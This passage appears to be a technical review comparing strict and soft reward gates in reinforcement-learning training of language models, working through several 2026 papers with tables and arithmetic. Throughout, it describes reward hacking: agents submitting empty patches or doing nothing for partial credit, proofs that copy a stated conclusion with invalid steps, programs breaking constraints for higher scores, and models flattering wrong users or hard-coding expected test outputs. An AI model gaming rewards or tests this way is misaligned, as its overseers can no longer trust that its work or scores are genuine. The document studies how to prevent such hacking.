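The second line is a strict gate: plan quality and record-keeping count toward the reward only if the plan satisfies every constraint. The constraint score counts either way. A plan that satisfies 59 of 60 constraints receives 24.6 points. Satisfying the last one can raise the reward to 96, assuming perfect record-keeping and a quality score of 93.4, the average among plans that satisfied every constraint.

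Two types of task have hard-zero gates, which remove even the constraint score. The order-screening gate described earlier covers 77 tasks. In another 28, the agent must repair a plan after a supplier cancels or a production line fails, and the reward is zero if the broken plan is still in place.

The repair tasks show why inactivity needs its own check. Their quality score rises as the agent changes less of the plan, so an untouched plan would score perfectly. The constraint gate would withhold that score while the plan violated any constraint, but the agent would still receive credit for constraints that already held. If 40% of them did, doing nothing would earn 10 points.

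In *Anchor*, an agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks, while the known best solutions received full marks on all of them. This is good evidence that the checks do not reward inactivity. *Anchor* tests existing models and does not train a policy on the reward, so these results are not evidence about training.

The order-screening gate might be easy to pass in training. It closes only if the agent has touched none of the relevant records, so a single change could reopen it and restore the partial credit. Sun and colleagues' agent similarly learned to do the minimum by submitting empty patches.

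## Experiments that compare strict and soft gates directly

Three language model papers from 2026 compare a strict gate with a more generous version of the same reward. The strict gate did better in all three, but the margins and the quality of the evidence differ widely. Most of the experiments described so far do not isolate the effect of a gate's shape. The satellite study compared soft gates with none, the brevity study compared a strict gate with none, and the software-agent study changed the threshold of a strict gate.

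### Credit for good reasoning in a failed proof

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, trained models on examination problems that define a new mathematical concept and then ask three increasingly hard questions about it. The third question usually asks for a proof of a given claim. The prompt included solutions to the first two questions during training but not during testing.

The judge, the language model o3-mini, compared each proof with a human-written solution. It marked the proof right or wrong and gave its reasoning a quality mark q from 1 to 5. Under the strict gate, a wrong proof earned nothing and a right one earned 0.6 + 0.4·min(1, q/4), which is between 0.7 and 1. Tu and colleagues chose this gate because the question already states the conclusion, so a model could copy it, add invalid steps and still receive a respectable mark for reasoning.

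They tested this choice on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using expert solutions as the training hints:

| Version | Credit for reasoning in a wrong proof | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gate | None | 45.65% | 21 of 46 |
| "Soft Gate" | Some | 41.30% | 19 of 46 |
| No gate | Full | 39.13% | 18 of 46 |

The paper gives no formula for the middle version, which is the leaky gate mentioned earlier.

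Only 46 of the data set's 151 problems were used for testing, and the other 105 were for training. The strict gate led the leaky version by two problems and the additive one by three. Even if the strict version had solved every problem that the others solved, plus those two or three, an exact sign test would give p-values of 0.5 and 0.25, far from significance. The strict figure is an average over three training runs with different seeds, which solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. Tu and colleagues do not report results by seed for the other two versions.

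### What the gate changed in groups of two

Tu and colleagues used GRPO with two responses per group. The advantages can then only be +1 and −1, or both 0 if the rewards are equal, so we can work out what the gate changed.

Suppose the version without a gate paid 0.6 for a right proof plus 0.4·min(1, q/4) for any proof. The judge's instructions limit a wrong proof to a mark of 3, so it would earn at most 0.3, and a right proof would still earn at least 0.7. The table gives the advantage of the first response in each pair, for quality marks of up to 4:

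| Pair | Strict gate | No gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right proof against wrong proof | 1 | 1 |
| Right proof, better reasoning against right proof, worse reasoning | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong proof, better reasoning against wrong proof, worse reasoning | 0 | 1 |

The two rewards differ only when both proofs are wrong. Before training, the model solved 17.9% of the final questions without hints, and at that rate both proofs would be wrong in 67% of pairs. The hints presumably made such pairs less common, but even at a 30% success rate, both proofs would be wrong in about half of pairs.

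By the same calculation, the middle, leaky version may have been equivalent to having no gate. If it rewarded wrong proofs more for better reasoning, but always less than right proofs, GRPO would have produced exactly the same advantages in both cases, because a small leak cancels out as described earlier. The one-problem difference between the leaky and additive versions would then be noise.

A further set of runs gives an idea of how large the noise is. Tu and colleagues varied the base reward of 0.6 while keeping the strict gate. In a group of two, this change cannot affect the advantages either, because a right proof still beats a wrong one and the division removes the scale. With the threshold for full marks kept at 4, the three settings should therefore have performed equally well:

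| Base reward | Accuracy, average of three seeds |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.75% |
| 0.6 | 45.65% |
| 0.7 | 42.03% |

These differences of up to 3.6 points are nearly as large as the strict gate's 4.35-point lead over the leaky version. The gate comparison also used the best of the nine settings that Tu and colleagues tried. The other eight averaged 41.6%, almost the same as the leaky gate's result.

The judge also adds some uncertainty. In tests of another model, o3-mini marked 19 of 46 proofs as right, while GPT-4o accepted 18 of the same proofs and DeepSeek-R1 17. The ablation is consistent with an advantage for the strict gate, but also with the gate making no difference.

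### Is the 0.0% hacking rate a measurement?

Tu and colleagues also report a "reward-hacking rate", which they define as the share of wrong proofs with a quality mark of 3 or more. It was 34.2% without a gate, 18.7% with the leaky gate and 0.0% with the strict one. Taken literally, 0.0% would mean that strict gating eliminated plausible-looking reasoning from all wrong proofs.

It does not fit the average quality mark, which was 3.89 for the strict version over all test responses. If no wrong proof had reached a mark of 3, the highest possible average would be

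0.4565·5 + 0.5435·2 = 3.37

even if every right proof had received full marks. To reach 3.89, nearly all the wrong proofs must have received a 3, which would make the rate close to 100%.

The 0.0% probably counts wrong proofs that *earned reward* for a high quality mark. A strict gate makes that number zero whatever the model writes, so it doesn't show what the model learned. Measuring the effect on behaviour would require a judge to mark the wrong proofs from all three trained models in the same way, whether or not the mark earned reward during training.

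By the same calculation, the leaky version's average mark could not have exceeded 3.35, but the paper reports 3.45. The strict version's average reward of 0.35 is possible under the reward formula only if the correct proofs averaged about 2 or less for reasoning. These inconsistencies make the quality marks weak evidence for any of the three versions.

### Breaking constraints for a higher score

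Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, ran a much larger comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct to write Python programs for a selection problem. A program receives a list of items, each with a value, and a further value for some pairs of items chosen together. It must find the set with the highest total while obeying four kinds of constraint:

- The number of items must lie between a minimum and a maximum.
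- Some items require another item to be in the set.
- Some pairs of items exclude each other.
- Each group of items may contribute at most one.

A selection that satisfies all of these is *feasible*. The pair values can outweigh the single values, so a program that picks the best remaining item each time often does badly.

The reward adds three terms:

R = 0.1·format + 0.2·execution + 0.7·score

The score is the total value of the selection, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the main version, which Massoudi and colleagues call Hero, a strict gate sets it to 0 if the selection breaks any constraint. The alternative subtracts 0.15 for each violation:

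score = max(0, min(1, S − 0.15·N))

Here S is the rescaled value and N is the number of violations. The formula behaves like a soft gate, since the reward shrinks as violations accumulate and reaches zero by the seventh. But because the formula subtracts instead of multiplying, a violation removes a smaller share of a good selection's score than of a poor one's.

Both versions kept the same format and execution terms. The execution term rewards a program for running and for producing output in the right form. It adds 0.3 if the selection has no violations and otherwise subtracts 0.03 per violation, up to 0.2. The strict version therefore still gave the model feedback on whether it was getting closer to a feasible selection. The execution term also rewards code that mentions concepts such as graphs or neighbours, and penalizes programs that sort items by weight and ignore the pair values.

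With invented scores, and without those last two parts, the total rewards are:

| Selection | Strict gate | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No violations, S = 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| One violation, S = 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Two violations, S = 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Four violations, S = 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Under the graded penalty, breaking one constraint increases the reward if it raises S by more than about 0.24. Each further violation needs a gain of only about 0.16, because the program has already lost the feasibility bonus. Under the strict gate, no gain in value can make up for a violation.

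### Results over three seeds

Massoudi and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 new problems.

| | Strict gate | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible selections | 97.83% | 57.40% |
| Average gap to the best known solution | 4.09% | 43.50% |

The gap counts an infeasible selection as 100%, so most of the difference in the second row repeats the first. If g is the average gap among feasible selections, then for the graded penalty

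43.50 = 42.60 + 0.574·g

which gives a g of about 1.6%. The same calculation for the strict gate gives about 2.0%. The policies trained with the graded penalty therefore found good selections when they obeyed the constraints, although the problems on which they did so may have been easier. What they failed to learn was to obey the constraints reliably.

Their most common mistake was to choose an item without the item it required. The reward may explain this, because a required item can have a low or negative value, so leaving it out can raise the total while adding one violation.

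Massoudi and colleagues conclude that the strict gate created useful pressure to satisfy the constraints first, and did not merely make feedback sparse. Their training logs support the second claim. Early in training, groups of 64 programs contained an average of 23.3 feasible ones, and 89% of groups contained at least one. Late in training, the average had risen to 50.9.

Under the strict gate, a group with no feasible program still gave a signal, because the execution term distinguished programs with few violations from programs with many. GRPO would magnify that difference, which favours feasibility. Under the graded penalty, differences in S would often outweigh the difference in violations.

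### How much of the drop belongs to the gate

A difference of 40 percentage points over three seeds is far too large to blame on the test sample. It is less clear how much of it comes from the shape of the gate, because this training recipe was fragile. Nearly everything else that Massoudi and colleagues changed also lowered the share of feasible selections:

| Change to the main version | Feasible selections |
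|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| Add a reward for beating a simple greedy method | 65.3% |
| Add a penalty for similar programs | 61.3% |
| Simplify the execution term | 74.8% |
| Shorten the instructions in the prompt | 64.4% |
| Rescale the score differently | 70.4% |
| Replace the strict gate with the graded penalty | 57.4% |

The graded penalty did worst, but only four points worse than the penalty for similar programs. The rescaling change kept the strict gate and altered only the estimate of the highest possible total. Two of its three seeds produced feasible selections on 57.5% and 55.2% of problems, about the same as the graded penalty's average, so a strict gate can evidently end in the same failure. The third seed reached 98.5%.

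Massoudi and colleagues tested only one penalty, 0.15 per violation. At that size, breaking a rule could still increase the reward, and a penalty of 0.5 would have left much less room for this. The result is good evidence against this particular soft gate in a task where a program can count violations exactly and an infeasible selection is useless. They also applied the strict version to a factory scheduling problem, where 99.3% of the schedules were feasible, but they report no soft version for comparison.

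### Rewriting solutions without losing the answer

The third comparison is in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Training a model on expert solutions can damage its other abilities, partly because the experts write in a style the model would rarely produce. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a policy to rewrite the solutions in a style more natural to the model, and trained the model on the rewrites.

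The reward for a rewrite is

R = v + v·(λ₁·likelihood + λ₂·diversity)

where v is 1 if the final answer is right and a judge accepts the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The likelihood term is higher when the original model would be more likely to write the text itself, given only the question. The diversity term rewards a rewrite for adding variety to the accepted rewrites in its group.

The solution a model is most likely to write for a hard question is often wrong. Without the gate, the likelihood term could pull the policy away from the expert's answer and towards the model's own mistakes.

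Wang and colleagues compared this strict gate with "soft shaping", an additive reward that includes the likelihood and diversity terms even for failed rewrites. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, along with those for prompting without reinforcement learning.

| Rewriting method | Rewrites that pass | Mathematics average after training on them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 66.33% | 19.84 |
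| Additive reward | 71.58% | 19.52 |
| Strict gate | 74.96% | 21.12 |

The original model averaged 18.90 on the five mathematics benchmarks, so the strict version gained 2.2 points and the additive one 0.6.

The pass rate was probably measured on a large sample, because the rewriting stage covered 50,000 problems. A gap of 3.4 points would then be about 1,700 rewrites, which is too many to attribute to the choice of problems, though random variation in training could still explain it. The mathematics scores are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues replaced every failed rewrite with the expert's original solution, so the lower pass rate changed the training data for only about one problem in thirty. That seems too little to remove most of the gain. Perhaps the additive policy's accepted rewrites were also less useful, or the benchmark scores are noisy. The additive version scored slightly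 below prompt-only rewriting even though more of its rewrites passed, so a higher pass rate does not guarantee a better model.

The gated terms still had an effect under the strict gate. When Wang and colleagues removed the likelihood term from the strict version, the model's average score on general-knowledge tests fell from 43.17 to 39.37.

### How often the prerequisite was met at the start

A strict gate is most likely to fail during cold start, so the starting success rate matters as much as the result.

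| Comparison | What replaced the strict gate | Prerequisite met early on | Group size | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Some or full credit for reasoning in wrong proofs | 17.9% without hints | 2 | 46 problems |
| Massoudi and colleagues | A deduction of 0.15 per violation | 36% | 64 | 1,000 problems for each of three seeds |
| Wang and colleagues | Full auxiliary rewards for failed rewrites | About 66% | 10 | Rewrites of 50,000 problems, five benchmarks |

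The 66% is the pass rate for prompt-only rewriting, the nearest available figure for an untrained policy. At that rate, a group of ten would almost always contain at least one success.

None of these policies succeeded as rarely as the small software agent that solved one task in 500. The proof-writing model comes closest, because about two-thirds of its pairs would have contained no correct proof without hints. But its training prompts supplied two of the three steps, which is one way to avoid a cold start. These experiments therefore show that strict gates worked where the policy already met the prerequisite fairly often. They do not show whether a softer gate would help a policy that almost never meets it.

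We also learn little from these experiments about soft gates that use a multiplier that rises with partial success. Tu and colleagues softened the gate by rewarding wrong proofs, and Wang and colleagues removed it. Only the graded penalty used by Massoudi and colleagues depended on how badly a response failed.

### Turning up the strength of a soft gate

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, varied the strength of a true soft gate. Their prerequisite is that a response deserves its reward. A classifier, the auditor, examines the internal activity of the reward model and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine and not an exploit of the reward model's weaknesses. The gated reward is

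R·A^γ

With γ = 0 there is no gate, and a larger γ suppresses doubtful responses more strongly. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring responses, the auditor gave genuine ones an average A of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. Raising those two averages to different powers shows the effect:

| γ | Multiplier at A = 0.89 | Multiplier at A = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
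| 3 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

Beigi and colleagues tested the gate on three kinds of reward hacking: agreeing with users who are wrong, writing needlessly long answers, and passing coding tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected output. As γ rose from zero, hacking fell and the quality of the work improved. The best value was 2 for the first two problems and 3 for coding. At higher values, hacking kept falling, but the gate also began to suppress genuine work.

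The table suggests why. Raising γ from 2 to 6 barely lowers the reward for exploits, which has already fallen by 96% at γ = 2, but it cuts the reward for genuine responses from 0.79 to 0.50. The training objective contains a fixed penalty for drifting from the original model, so a smaller reward leaves less incentive to improve.

A high γ also distorts the choice between genuine responses. If the auditor gives one response 0.95 and another 0.80, their multipliers are 0.90 and 0.64 at γ = 2, and 0.74 and 0.26 at γ = 6. The policy then gains more by satisfying the auditor than by writing a better answer. Some distortion remained even at the best settings, where the rankings of genuine responses before and after gating had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.75.

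In this experiment too, the policy usually met the prerequisite at the start. Before reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B used tricks on 3.8% of the coding tasks and gave in to the user in 34.1% of the tests for agreement.

The sweep does not compare soft and strict gates. As γ grows, the multiplier falls towards zero for every response with an A below 1, whereas a strict gate with a threshold of, say, 0.5 would give full reward to every response above it. A strict gate would avoid the gradual loss of reward for genuine responses, but each error by the auditor would then either remove the whole reward or grant it in full. At the best settings, the auditor's error rates ranged from 4.4% to 8.6%. A program that counts broken constraints makes no such errors, which is one reason a strict gate may suit the selection problem better than this one.

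### Does a reward gate need to be smooth?

Verma recommends a smooth gate over a strict one in *What Broke & Why*, arguing that it keeps the reward differentiable and gives the policy a graded incentive to be correct. The first reason is weak because policy-gradient training does not differentiate the reward, which is also true for the satellite's gates.

The second reason is sound when the prerequisite gives partial credit, but the pull can also come from outside the gate. In the formula R = p + w·m(p)·g, the prerequisite term p already rewards partial success, whatever the shape of m. The selection experiment did this by giving a graded reward for feasibility outside a strict gate on the score. A soft gate also gives some of the gated reward before the prerequisite is fully met, and in that experiment this rewarded valuable selections that broke the constraints.

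Differentiability does matter for the sample-weighting gate in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, because each sample's weight depends on the gate's slope, and a strict gate has no slope except at its threshold. On a simulated running robot, a moderately steep gate worked best. A flatter one did worse, and a nearly strict one scored 1,756, not far above the 1,630 of ordinary PPO. This result favours a soft gate, but the dependence on slope does not apply to reward terms.
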